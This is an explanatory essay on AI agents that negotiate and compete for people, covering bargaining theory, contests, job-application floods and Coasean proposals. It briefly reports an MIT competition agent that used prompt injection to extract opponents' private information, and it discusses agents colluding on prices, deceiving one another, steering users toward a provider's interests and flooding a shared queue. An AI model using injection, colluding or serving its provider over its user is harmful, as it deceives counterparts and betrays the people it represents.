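# Competition between AI agents acting for people, and whether they can settle it without human mediation

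## What it means for AI agents to compete and settle on people's behalf

An AI agent is a software system that runs on an AI model, pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for example by sending messages, making offers or paying. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, a term that economists such as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, borrow from the study of human representatives. People and firms now use agents to shop, negotiate with suppliers and buy advertising. As the practice spreads, agents will more often deal with other agents whose principals have different interests. It is an open question how much the two agents may decide without asking anyone, and the question is harder when their principals are rivals rather than trading partners.

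### A bicycle sale between two agents

The French technology site Clubic gives the example of a buyer's agent and a seller's agent haggling over a used bicycle. Suppose Anna, the seller, would accept no less than $220, and Ben, the buyer, would pay up to $300. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Anna and Ben each give their agent a mandate, which sets out its goals, its limits and whether it may close the deal alone.

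Any price between $220 and $300, the bargaining range, leaves both people better off than no sale. The sale creates a surplus of $80, the total gain compared with no deal. At a price of $250, Anna gains $30 and Ben gains $50; at $280, Anna gains $60 and Ben gains $20. If Ben's ceiling were $200, there would be no bargaining range, and the best the agents could do for Anna and Ben would be to find that out quickly.

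Neither agent knows the other side's reservation price, and neither principal gains by revealing their own. If Anna's agent learns that Ben's ceiling is $300, Ben will probably pay close to that. But concealment is also risky, because if both agents hold out for most of the $80, they may break off talks even though a deal was possible.

Real mandates are seldom a single number. Shahidi and colleagues observe that a person selling a house cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may weigh the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, and cannot write them all down. The agent may also misread a preference that the principal states clearly.

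Haggling over the price only moves money between Anna and Ben, but their agents can also increase the surplus. If Anna owns a lock worth $5 to her and $25 to Ben, adding it to the sale raises the surplus from $80 to $100. The agents can then choose a price that leaves both people better off than if only the bicycle were sold.

Rivals for a fixed prize have less room to bargain, but they can still save what they would spend on fighting. Two heirs might claim the same painting, worth $100,000. If they go to court, they enter what economists call a contest, a competition in which rivals spend effort or money to win a prize and the losers do not get their spending back. If each heir would spend $30,000 on the lawsuit and has an even chance of winning, going to court is worth $20,000 on average to each of them (half of $100,000, minus $30,000). Both do better by settling if each gets more than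 $20,000 of the painting's value. The bargaining range for either heir therefore runs from $20,000 to $80,000, and the surplus from settling is the $60,000 they save in legal costs.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose the heirs go to court but could agree to limit what they spend. Each can spend either $10,000 or $30,000, and each heir's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, a common assumption in the theory of contests. The table shows each heir's expected gain in thousands of dollars, with A's first and B's second.

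| | B spends $10,000 | B spends $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **A spends $10,000** | 40, 40 | 15, 45 |
| **A spends $30,000** | 45, 15 | 20, 20 |

When A spends $30,000 and B spends $10,000, A wins three times in four and can expect $75,000 − $30,000 = $45,000, while B can expect $25,000 − $10,000 = $15,000. A does better by spending $30,000 whatever B does, since A can expect $45,000 instead of $40,000 if B spends $10,000, and $20,000 instead of $15,000 if B spends $30,000. The same holds for B, so both spend $30,000 and can expect $20,000 each, although they could have expected $40,000 each if both had spent $10,000. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, after Albert Tucker's 1950 story of two suspects, each of whom gains by testifying against the other.

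Making the agents cleverer does not remove the dilemma. Two agents could promise restraint on behalf of the heirs, but each heir would still gain if their own agent broke its promise. Cooperation requires a change in the payoffs. When the same parties meet repeatedly, a party that breaks a promise may lose more in later rounds than it gains now. In a single meeting, the parties can use a commitment device, which is anything that penalizes a party for breaking its word or makes breaking it impossible. For example, each heir could put down a $10,000 deposit and lose it if they spend more than the lower amount. Overspending against a restrained opponent would then bring 35 instead of 45, which is less than the 40 from restraint. Restraint would also be better against an opponent who overspends (15 rather than 10).

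Other people can be worse off when the parties escape this situation. Two shops that would both profit from high prices, but that each gain by undercutting the other, are in the same position as the heirs, and their customers benefit from it. If the shops' agents found a way to keep prices high, that would be collusion, which is coordination between competitors, by agreement or by tacit adjustment, that leaves customers or other outsiders worse off.

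### Four ways a clash can end

Bargaining is the most familiar way for two agents to settle a conflict without a human mediator. They exchange offers, as in the bicycle sale, until they agree or one of them walks away.

They can also agree to a forecast-based settlement, which divides the stakes according to a prediction of how the contest would have ended. If the heirs' agents both accept a forecast that A has a 70 per cent chance of winning the lawsuit, A takes $70,000 of the painting's value and B takes $30,000. If they had gone to court, at a cost of $30,000 each, A could have expected $40,000 and B nothing. The agents can still dispute what the forecast should be.

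Agents do not need to agree on an outcome when a market or an arbiter decides it. An arbiter is a neutral program or body that decides the result by applying fixed rules to the parties' submissions. The principals accept the rules beforehand, and the agents then submit their bids or claims. In an auction, for example, the highest bid wins whether or not the other bidders agree.

If all of these fail, one side prevails by force or the other gives up. In commerce, force usually means outspending a rival, shutting it out or deceiving it. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from its retail site in autumn 2026, and no negotiation between agents could get around the block. Deception can also be technical. According to Clubic, one of the most effective agents in a negotiation competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used prompt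 injection, hiding instructions in its messages that led opposing agents to give away private information.

"Without human mediation" means, in all four cases, that no person steps in between the first move and the result. People still set the mandate beforehand and accept or contest the result afterwards. How much they decide varies a good deal. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in the United States on 13 November 2026, lets an agent pay, but the user checks the goods, the amount and the card and confirms each purchase, according to Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. The retailer Walmart announced a looser arrangement in October. Its customers approve each purchase by default, but they can let an agent settle small purchases alone up to a limit, for example $50, $100 or $200. Walmart may still ask for approval within that limit.

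### Where agents meet agents in late 2026

Most of what shopping agents do is closer to running an errand than to bargaining. They fill the cart, enter the shipping and payment details and check out, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026). The volume is small. Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday 2026, against $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same shopping days a year earlier. That ratio, one dollar in two thousand, is probably somewhat too low, because the $20 million went through Stripe's digital wallet, Link, which handles only part of the company's agent transactions. The consultancy Bain estimates that agents account for 0.4 per cent of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2 per cent of their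 value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026).

Orders placed by AI agents are growing rapidly, but from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many on its own network in the days around Black Friday as in the 2025 peak season. Shoppers remain wary of letting AI handle payment. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of adults have used AI for some shopping task, while 23 per cent trust it to handle transactions for them. A test by the card company Visa, which iProUP also reports, gives shoppers some reason for caution. The 22 agents each made 15 purchases, and only 57 per cent of the purchases met the user's needs.

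Clubic reports that some personal agents in the United States negotiate their users' bills with companies' customer services. Firms have taken negotiation further in procurement, the buying of goods and services from suppliers. Vertice (2026), which sells procurement software, claims that its agent Ana has handled more than 4,000 live negotiations over software contracts, with average savings of 18 per cent. Customers can let Ana work alone or review each round. Its competitor Pactum (2026) claims more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises as users. Both companies' figures come from press releases. Both products act for the buyer, so the supplier may well be represented by a human salesperson. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) suggests that a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent may eventually bargain over when to pay an invoice, and at what discount.

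Advertising has come closer to putting agents on both sides. Under the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), an open standard, a buyer's agent turns a campaign brief into a structured request, a seller's agent matches it with audiences and advertising space, and the campaign goes ahead once both sides agree. Magnite (2026), a company that sells advertising space for publishers, ran its first such test in December 2025 using a buyer's agent from the firm Scope3, and described the whole field as extremely early. AdExchanger's *How Does Agentic Buying Work In CTV?* reports that by October 2026 some agencies were using AI to manage television advertising in their daily work, with people making the final decisions. Two-sided trading lagged behind. *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) cites the chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, who judged that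 neither AdCP nor its rival AAMP, from the standards body IAB Tech Lab, was running at scale in September 2026.

Agents from different makers need shared formats before they can deal with one another. Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets them exchange information and coordinate tasks, as Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) explains. The Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for purchases, connects agents, shops and payment companies without a separate integration for each pair. Google began offering checkout through it in Canada in November 2026. Only 20 per cent of the agent orders on Forter's network went through any commerce protocol in the week of 23 November. Another protocol, x402, lets agents pay online services and sellers automatically. Agents' payments over blockchains are tiny so far. Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*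 reports 68.3 million of them in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in all, or about five cents each.

The clearest cases of one agent bargaining with another are still demonstrations. *What happens when agency execs negotiate against AI agents* describes a game, built by the trade publication Digiday, in which AI agents represent the buyer and the seller of advertising. Digiday had two agency executives try it. In Project Deal, a one-week experimental marketplace inside the AI company Anthropic, agents traded employees' real belongings for real money.

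Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is consulting law firms on how its agents should behave in a negotiation, according to the Financial Times report *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026). The report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's summary in *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* The company reportedly wants to learn how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. Its work on "negotiating norms" covers how often an agent should ask its user for guidance, and how it should judge whether other agents are reliable without growing steadily more suspicious. One idea is a digitally signed document that records the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow, which Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares to a power of attorney.

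An agent's loyalty to its user can conflict with fairness to the other party, even in the sale of a bicycle. If Ben's agent could buy the bicycle for $230 but offers $260 because that splits the surplus evenly, it gives away $30 of Ben's money, and Ben may not have agreed to that.

### The four positions

Advocates of free bargaining would let agents negotiate over anything the people they represent may lawfully trade. They argue that agents lower transaction costs (the costs of finding a partner, negotiating, and checking and enforcing a deal), which makes worthwhile some agreements that people previously had no time for. Supporters of forecast-based settlement would also have agents end costly contests by predicting who would win and dividing the stakes accordingly. Those who favor tighter limits would confine agents to markets and arbiters with rules written for them, because unrestricted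 agents may deceive one another, collude, or prolong fights that leave everyone worse off. The most cautious would keep a person involved in every important decision, so that someone who understands the stakes consents to the result and is accountable for it.

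## What changes when every competitor has an agent

An agent that drafts a legal brief or a job application in a minute may save the person it acts for an evening's work. When every rival has such an agent, that saving can disappear because the rivals put the time and money back into competing.

### Ten times the work for the same money

Suppose the two heirs with claims to the $100,000 painting can each buy as many hours of legal work as they like at $100 an hour. As before, each heir's chance of winning equals their share of the total, now counted in hours. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock's 1980 model. Corchón's *The theory of contests* applies the same framework to lobbying, election advertising and bids to host the Olympic Games.

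An heir should keep buying hours until the next one costs as much as it is worth. When each heir has bought 250 hours, one more raises the buyer's chance of winning by about a tenth of a percentage point. With a $100,000 painting at stake, that increase is worth $100, the price of the hour, so both stop there. Each has spent $25,000, so together they have spent half the painting's value on the lawsuit.

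Now suppose both heirs have agents that do the same work for $10 an hour. At 250 hours each, where they stopped before, another hour is still worth $100 but costs only $10, so both continue to 2,500 hours, where the next hour is worth $10. Each heir again spends $25,000 for an even chance of winning. In general, if n equal rivals compete for a prize V and a unit of effort costs c, each puts in V(n − 1)/(n²c) units and spends V(n − 1)/n², which does not depend on c. A forecast-based settlement would save the heirs the entire $50,000, provided they could agree on the forecast.

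The formula assumes that every hour of work costs the same. People get tired and run out of free time, so their tenth hour is usually harder for them than their first. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) gives the corresponding result for rising costs. If x units of effort cost x² instead of x, two equal rivals together use up a quarter of the prize instead of half. An agent's thousandth hour costs about as much as its first, so a contest could use up a larger share of the prize once agents replace tired people, even though each hour is far cheaper.

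### The advantage of having the only agent

The outcome is very different when only heir A has an agent. In the table, both heirs are assumed to know each other's costs and to choose their best response.

| | A's hours | B's hours | Spending by each heir | A's chance of winning | A's expected gain | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an agent | 250 | 250 | $25,000 | 50% | $25,000 | $25,000 |
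| Both have agents | 2,500 | 2,500 | $25,000 | 50% | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Only A has an agent | 826 | 83 | $8,300 | 91% | $82,600 | $800 |

B cuts back because the lawsuit has become nearly hopeless, so A can cut back too. The same would happen if both heirs had agents but A's did ten times as much work per dollar, an extreme case of the agent quality gap.

People may rush to adopt agents that leave them no better off as a group. Suppose an agent in this example costs $10,000 to set up. Buying one raises A's expected gain from $25,000 to $72,600 if B has none, and from $800 to $15,000 if B has one. Both heirs therefore buy an agent and end up with $15,000 each, instead of the $25,000 each they would have had without agents. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with buying an agent in place of overspending.

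Late adopters have less to gain than early ones. The first heir to adopt an agent would pay up to about $57,600 for it, and the second only about $24,200. At any price in between, one heir buys an agent, the other doesn't, and the lopsided result in the last row of the table becomes permanent.

One-sided adoption does make the lawsuit cheaper, at $16,500 in total instead of $50,000. But legal spending is only part of the possible loss. Economists usually expect rivals who value a prize differently to spend less on fighting for it, though the prize may then go to the person who values it less. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) adds this loss to the spending and finds that the largest possible total is the same with unequal rivals as with equal ones. If B cares far more about the painting and A wins it because of a better agent, the legal bill understates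 the damage, unless A later sells the painting to B.

Evidence on latecomers among AI systems is thin. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who chose among six question-answering systems and came to prefer those that had answered correctly. A seventh system joined halfway through. A very accurate newcomer won 36 per cent of the questions, more than the 29 per cent proportional to its accuracy. A middling newcomer won 12 per cent, slightly less than its proportional share of 13 per cent, in a market where one system already handled about half the questions. Because both the newcomer's quality and the state of the market differed between the two trials, their effects cannot be separated. The systems also competed for users rather than acting for them.

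### Application floods and the fate of the cover letter

Cheap effort also attracts rivals who would otherwise not compete. By the formula above, two equal rivals together spend 50 per cent of the prize, five spend 80 per cent, ten spend 90 per cent and a hundred spend 99 per cent. With a hundred rivals, each pays $990 for a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning $100,000.

Job applications provide the best evidence so far. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. The average job attracted 28.9 applications before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 62.7 afterwards. Employers filled nearly the same share of jobs as before, so an application's chance of success fell by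 more than half.

Workers spent less time on each application after ChatGPT, but applicants as a group appear to have spent more time competing for each job. The average time between opening a job post and applying fell from 1.47 to 1.08 minutes. Multiplying that time by the number of applications gives roughly 43 minutes of applicants' time per job before ChatGPT and 68 minutes after it. The average winning bid fell slightly, from $113 to $108. The time totals are approximate because Galdin and Silbert had usable times for only about 70 per cent of applications, and the later average covers only jobs posted from late March 2024. Other changes on the platform may also have contributed to these differences.

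The flood matters more because the best applicants are now harder for employers to pick out. A carefully tailored proposal used to be what economists call a signal of ability, because it took effort that able workers found easier. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score how closely each proposal engaged with the job post. Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers put much less value on a high score, and the score no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

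To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent. The total gain to employers and workers fell by only 1 per cent, partly because workers no longer had to spend time writing. The harm in this simulation fell mostly on able workers, who lost jobs to cheaper and weaker competitors.

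*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines a tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023, which writes a tailored cover letter with one click. Only members on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare workers who gained access with those who did not. Access made cover letters match the job posts more closely. It also raised the chance that an employer would get in touch by 5.2 per cent, although that estimate did not hold up in every check. Across the market, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent, and the researchers found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages. Individual workers may have gained without any benefit to the market as a whole, as one would expect when they compete for a fixed number of jobs. But both studies use the same platform, and permanent jobs with interviews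 and references may work differently.

Employers responded by relying more on workers' track records. The correlation between a worker's reputation score and a reply rose by 22 per cent, which helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. Some human effort also moved to editing. The same worker was more likely to get an offer after spending longer revising the tool's draft, and one standard deviation of extra editing time went with an increase of about two-thirds of the average offer rate. Cui and colleagues cannot tell whether editing led to the offers or workers took more care over jobs that suited them.

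### Why easier tests may not help applicants

College admissions raise the same problem with higher stakes. The SAT, a standardized test that many American students take, recently became shorter to reduce stress. Some critics want harder exams instead. Frankel and Kartik argue that neither change necessarily reduces the share of the benefit that students use up proving their ability. If a test becomes easier for everyone in the same proportion, strong students must score higher to stand out, so they end up putting in as much effort as before.

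In the simplest version of the model, students waste a share of the benefit equal to β/(β + σ), where β measures how steeply the reward rises with a person's perceived ability and σ measures how quickly the cost of signaling falls as real ability rises. If both equal 1, students waste half the benefit. The formula does not include the test's general difficulty. More applicants for the same number of places push β up, and with enough applicants the waste approaches 100 per cent. If agents let each student apply to 50 colleges instead of ten, they could raise the waste in this way without changing the test.

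Agents may also lower σ by helping weak applicants more than strong ones. On Freelancer.com, workers who had written well-tailored letters before the tool arrived improved less when they got access to it. If σ fell from 1 to 0.5 while β stayed at 1, the wasted share would rise from 50 to 67 per cent. Past some point strong applicants may stop trying to distinguish themselves, as in Galdin and Silbert's simulation. That saves everyone the effort, but colleges and employers then have to guess who is strong. Frankel and Kartik show that guessing can be the better outcome when applicants differ little in ability, and that signals that take effort are worth having when they differ a lot. Their model leaves out what students learn while preparing, and that learning would make the effort less wasteful.

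In academic hiring, professors also compete through their assistants. In the model of *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), when one professor adopts AI to raise a research assistant's output, every other assistant looks worse by comparison. The other professors then adopt it too, and the assistants have to produce more just to keep their rank.

### Races for speed and crowded queues

Financial markets went through a similar race with older automation. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) compared a futures contract traded in Chicago with a fund traded in New York that tracks the same index of American shares. When the price of one moves, the first trader to react can still buy or sell the other at its old price. As traders paid for faster connections, the median length of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the median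 profit from each stayed about the same.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied London Stock Exchange messages that include failed attempts to trade, so they could see who lost each race as well as who won. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100 index, and a typical race lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. The researchers estimated that about $5 billion a year was at stake in such races in stock markets worldwide. Unlike the weaker side in a Tullock contest, which always has some chance of winning, a trader who arrives a millionth of a second late gets nothing. Contests for rental flats or concert tickets that agents win by replying first could become similarly concentrated.

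Agents can also crowd one another out without gaining any advantage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed queues of jobs for a computer system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

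Anthropic attributes such failures to agents being too similar when they run on the same model. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project. When people meet a long queue, some wait, some leave and some come back later, but near-identical agents may all push harder at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more because they will have different instructions and run on different models. Its report gives the count for a single run and no comparison with people, so the queue illustrates how congestion starts but is weak evidence of how often it will happen.

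### When cheaper effort is a real saving

Much of the work people will give agents involves no competition. A shopper who compares 200 products instead of five finds a better one and takes nothing from other shoppers. Shahidi and colleagues point to phone contracts, where many customers choose a plan that does not fit their usage, and the phone company profits from the mistake. An agent that knows the customer's habits could choose the right plan. Agents could also help people, such as a family that buys a home once a decade, deal with a more experienced party.

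Some kinds of help improve the outcome even when people are competing. Cui and colleagues cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and others of a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar in job applications. The tool improved workers' chances of getting hired, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. Correcting errors probably makes an able person's application easier to read, but a tool that writes the whole letter can also make applicants seem to have taken care when they haven't.

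The hardest case is the person who could never afford a representative. Suppose heir A has always had cheap legal help and heir B now gets an equally good agent. B's expected gain rises from $800 to $25,000, and total spending on the lawsuit rises from $16,500 to $50,000. The contest becomes fairer but more expensive. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much it matters that the right person wins, and in court it matters a great deal.

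Agents are most likely to save effort, or use it well, when the work creates something of value. Corchón notes that someone who cared about society's welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might subsidize a contest for the best research. A thousand extra hours spent testing a new drug can benefit patients whichever company wins, but spending that time on legal argument over a painting doesn't create another painting.

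Competitors also spend more when the result depends more on their effort. In Corchón's general formula, spending is proportional to a number that measures this dependence, so halving the number halves the spending. Employers who stop rewarding polished letters therefore give applicants less reason to polish them, but the employers then need another way to tell applicants apart.

When rivals' effort is limited, lower costs can save them money. If the court accepted no more than 250 hours' worth of argument from each heir, agents would cut each heir's bill from $25,000 to $2,500. Freelancer.com similarly limits free members to six applications a month, and members on the plan that includes the letter-writing tool to 100. But a limit on each worker does not stop more workers from applying, and every additional application takes up the employer's time. The applicant loses none of that time, so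 an agent that considers only its own principal's costs will send the application even when the chance of success is tiny.

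## The case for letting agents bargain freely

The time an employer loses to a hopeless application is an externality, a loss that one person's decision causes someone else. Governments usually deal with externalities through rules, bans or taxes. Supporters of free bargaining think the people affected could often do better by paying one another, if negotiating takes little enough time and money.

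They take the argument from *The Problem of Social Cost*, a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. If bargaining costs nothing and the law is clear about who holds which right, the parties will settle on the arrangement that is worth most to them in total, because under any other arrangement they could still make a deal that benefits all of them. Who holds the right at the start only determines who pays whom. Economists call this the Coase theorem. Coase knew that real bargaining is rarely free, and he used the theorem as a benchmark to show what the costs of bargaining prevent.

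### A noisy bar and twenty neighbours

A bar wants to hold a concert until 2 a.m. on a Friday, and the late hours would bring it $600 in profit. Each of its twenty neighbours would lose sleep worth $20 to them, or $400 in all. The late hours are therefore worth $200 more than the lost sleep.

If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the bar can pay them $25 each and keep $100, which leaves every neighbour $5 ahead. If the bar has a right to play, the neighbours could offer at most $400 for silence, and the bar would refuse. The concert takes place in both cases, but in the second each neighbour loses $20.

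Now suppose that finding the neighbours, talking to them and writing an agreement costs $15 per home. That makes $300, more than the $200 the deal would create, so the bar doesn't try. If agents cut the cost to 50 cents per home, the deal goes through and leaves $190 to share.

The same can happen the other way round. On a Tuesday, a late concert might bring the bar only $150 while costing the neighbours $400. If the bar has the right to play, the neighbours would pay it $200 to stop early, but not if organising the payment costs another $300.

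| Concert | Cost of bargaining | Neighbours have a right to quiet | Bar has a right to play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | $300 | No concert; $200 of value lost | Concert |
| Friday | $10 | Concert; the bar pays | Concert |
| Tuesday | $300 | No concert | Concert; $250 of value lost |
| Tuesday | $10 | No concert | No concert; the neighbours pay |

The law determines whether there is music when bargaining is difficult, but when bargaining is easy, people agree on the more valuable use on both nights. The example assumes that everyone is honest about what the concert is worth to them. Hidden reservation prices can prevent a deal even when bargaining is effortless.

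### Demand, supply and new market designs

Shahidi and colleagues apply this reasoning to markets, starting from a 1937 article by Coase. He explained that firms exist because using markets is costly. A company does a job itself when finding, negotiating with and monitoring an outside supplier would cost more. Most of that cost is human labour, which agents could replace.

People will want agents for the results, not for the experience of using them. Some users will get better decisions, and others will accept equally good or slightly worse ones to save effort. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to catch on first where people already hire human representatives or where large platforms match strangers, as in property, hiring and holiday rentals. The larger effect may come from negotiations that nobody would have bothered to start. An agent can bargain without taking up its user's free time,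 so it could begin negotiating in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027, with many owners at once.

Human representatives often charge a percentage of the deal, partly because the best are scarce. Companies can copy software at almost no cost, which should keep the price of agents low. But if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes, and richer users would then buy better representation. Shahidi and colleagues also distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform lends its visitors, which they compare to rented bowling shoes. A user's own agent can compare shops, while the platform's agent has better information about the platform but may steer the user towards what suits its owner.

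The last step concerns market designs that economists admire but people find too laborious. One is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each job seeker applies to their first choice, and each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants apply to their next choice, and the rounds continue until nobody has another application to make. At the end, no job seeker and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches, and job seekers gain nothing by misstating their preferences.

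The procedure requires everyone to rank the jobs, perhaps thousands of them. An agent could produce a person's ranking from a few sentences. In their 2025 draft, Shahidi and colleagues describe a crowdworker who wrote that they liked puzzles and refused tasks that took over 30 minutes, paid under $10 an hour or required audio recording. A language model can use that text to rank the available tasks and predict that the worker would also dislike recording video.

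Agents could also ask questions that people find awkward to ask. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but fear what the employer will infer. If both sides commit their agents to asking every lawful question, the employer learns nothing about the applicant from this one. But Shahidi and colleagues treat whether agents will leave people better off overall as an empirical question.

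### Krier's proposal for streets, buildings and parks

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier extends the idea from purchases to disputes that governments now settle. Krier leads a policy team at the AI company Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He argues that officials resort to blunt rules because they cannot know how much each person cares. A personal agent could bargain based on its user's specific preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday.

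His main example is a delivery truck. A family whose child has asthma has its agent post a high price for diesel vehicles to enter the street. The truck's agent compares that price with the cost of a detour, then pays or drives round. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the residents' agents lower their prices to clear the way. Escrowed payments and records of who has kept past agreements would enforce most of these small contracts.

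Krier would treat diet similarly, with a private bargain instead of a government tax on sugar. A health insurer's agent could offer a customer a lower premium for letting their own agent discourage sugary purchases. A drinks company might respond by discounting a healthier product.

Public goods such as parks are harder, because people benefit from them whether or not they pay. Krier expects agents to help by forming coalitions almost instantly, so that 10,000 residents near a factory could name a joint price for accepting its emissions. That removes the effort of organising, but people still have a reason to let others pay. Suppose a park costs $50,000 and is worth $10 to each of 10,000 residents. Their agents could all pledge $5 on condition that everyone joins, but then a single refusal would stop the park from being built. If the pledges instead take effect once 9,000 people join, at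 $5.56 each, every resident would rather be among the 1,000 who don't pay.

Krier limits what money can decide. He would have agents vote on community values, with equal weight for each person, and leave the state to run the courts, enforce contracts and ban dangers that no payment could make acceptable, such as engineered pathogens. The boundary between bargaining and voting is unclear, however. He lists neighbourhood character among the matters for a vote, yet treats an ugly building in a residential street as a question of what the developer will pay. The choice of method can decide the result. In the Friday example, bargaining allows the concert to go ahead, but in a vote, the twenty neighbours would probably defeat the bar owner and stop it.

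The idea also appears in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British public research funding agency, in which Obadia (2026) foresees agents that represent people faithfully and negotiate and verify agreements cheaply. Krier's and Obadia's statements are not independent, since Krier thanks Obadia for comments on his essay.

### Wealth and starting rights

A bargain measures what people will pay or accept, which depends on what they own. A neighbour who is behind on the rent may sell a night's sleep for $20, while a richer one would refuse $200. Krier acknowledges this and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights to a factory because he needs the cash.

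He also accepts that people tend to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Suppose the bar's neighbours would pay $20 each for quiet but want $35 each to give it up. If they hold the right, they ask for $700 and there is no concert. If the bar holds it, they offer $400 and the concert goes ahead. Who holds the right at the start now changes the outcome, even though bargaining is free.

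Krier would begin with the rights that existing law provides and leave changes to democratic politics. He also proposes vouchers or computing credits so that everyone can afford an agent. These would narrow the gap in agent quality, but a poor client will still settle for less, even with an excellent agent. If residents of a poor district would each accept $50 for a factory's smoke and residents of a rich one would each want $5,000, the factory will go to the poor district however well its residents organise. Krier could fairly reply that they would at least receive the money, which today they often don't.

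### Holdouts

Deals with many parties are also vulnerable to holdouts. If the bar needs all twenty neighbours to agree and nineteen have accepted $20, the last can demand up to $220. When several neighbours hold out to be last, the concert doesn't go ahead.

Krier suggests a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that exaggerating can prevent the deal but cannot raise a member's own payment. This is true if the bar sets the price. When the bar offers $30 each, a neighbour who would accept $20 gains nothing by entering $29 and loses the deal by entering $31. But if the price depends on the members' entries, whoever enters the highest figure can raise it.

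A common price also works badly when some neighbours lose more than others. Suppose nineteen of them lose $15 each and the twentieth, who has a newborn, loses $115. The total harm is still $400, but the bar would have to pay everyone $115, or $2,300 in total, to get the parent's consent. If the bar pays the parent more than the others, everyone has a reason to say they have a newborn.

Two further safeguards would make refusal expensive. People who name a high price would regularly pay a percentage of it. At 1 per cent a year, a homeowner who wants $10 million to accept a development would owe $100,000 annually. A group that blocks a project would also compensate people harmed by the decision, such as tenants facing higher rents. Both measures penalise sincere objectors along with opportunists. They also weaken residents' original right, and someone has to impose that change. Krier says such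 institutions can be voluntary, but a resident who plans to hold out has no reason to join one.

### Floods of offers

Free bargaining could overwhelm people with proposals, as AI-written applications overwhelmed employers on Freelancer.com. One reader replied to Krier's essay that some transaction costs are useful because bearing them shows that a person is serious.

Shahidi and colleagues recommend charging agents for the nuisance they cause. They point to Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites and has introduced a way for site owners to bill agents for reading their pages. Social networks might also charge for each post. If a message earns its sender half a cent on average and costs the recipient two cents to process, a two-cent fee makes it not worth sending, while a sender with a realistic chance of a deal will still pay. The fee restores a little of the transaction cost that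 agents removed, and it is harder on an unemployed applicant than on a company. A free allowance for each person would reduce that burden, but the platform would have to be able to tell a thousand people from one person with a thousand accounts.

### The company behind the agent

Krier pictures an agent's loyalties as nested dolls, with the law on the outside, then the terms of the company that provides the agent, and the user at the centre. The provider's terms therefore limit what the agent will do for its user, and the provider may earn money from advertising or from its own shop. Krier relies on competition to stop providers from putting their own interests ahead of their users'. He argues that users can switch agents very easily and will abandon those that serve them badly.

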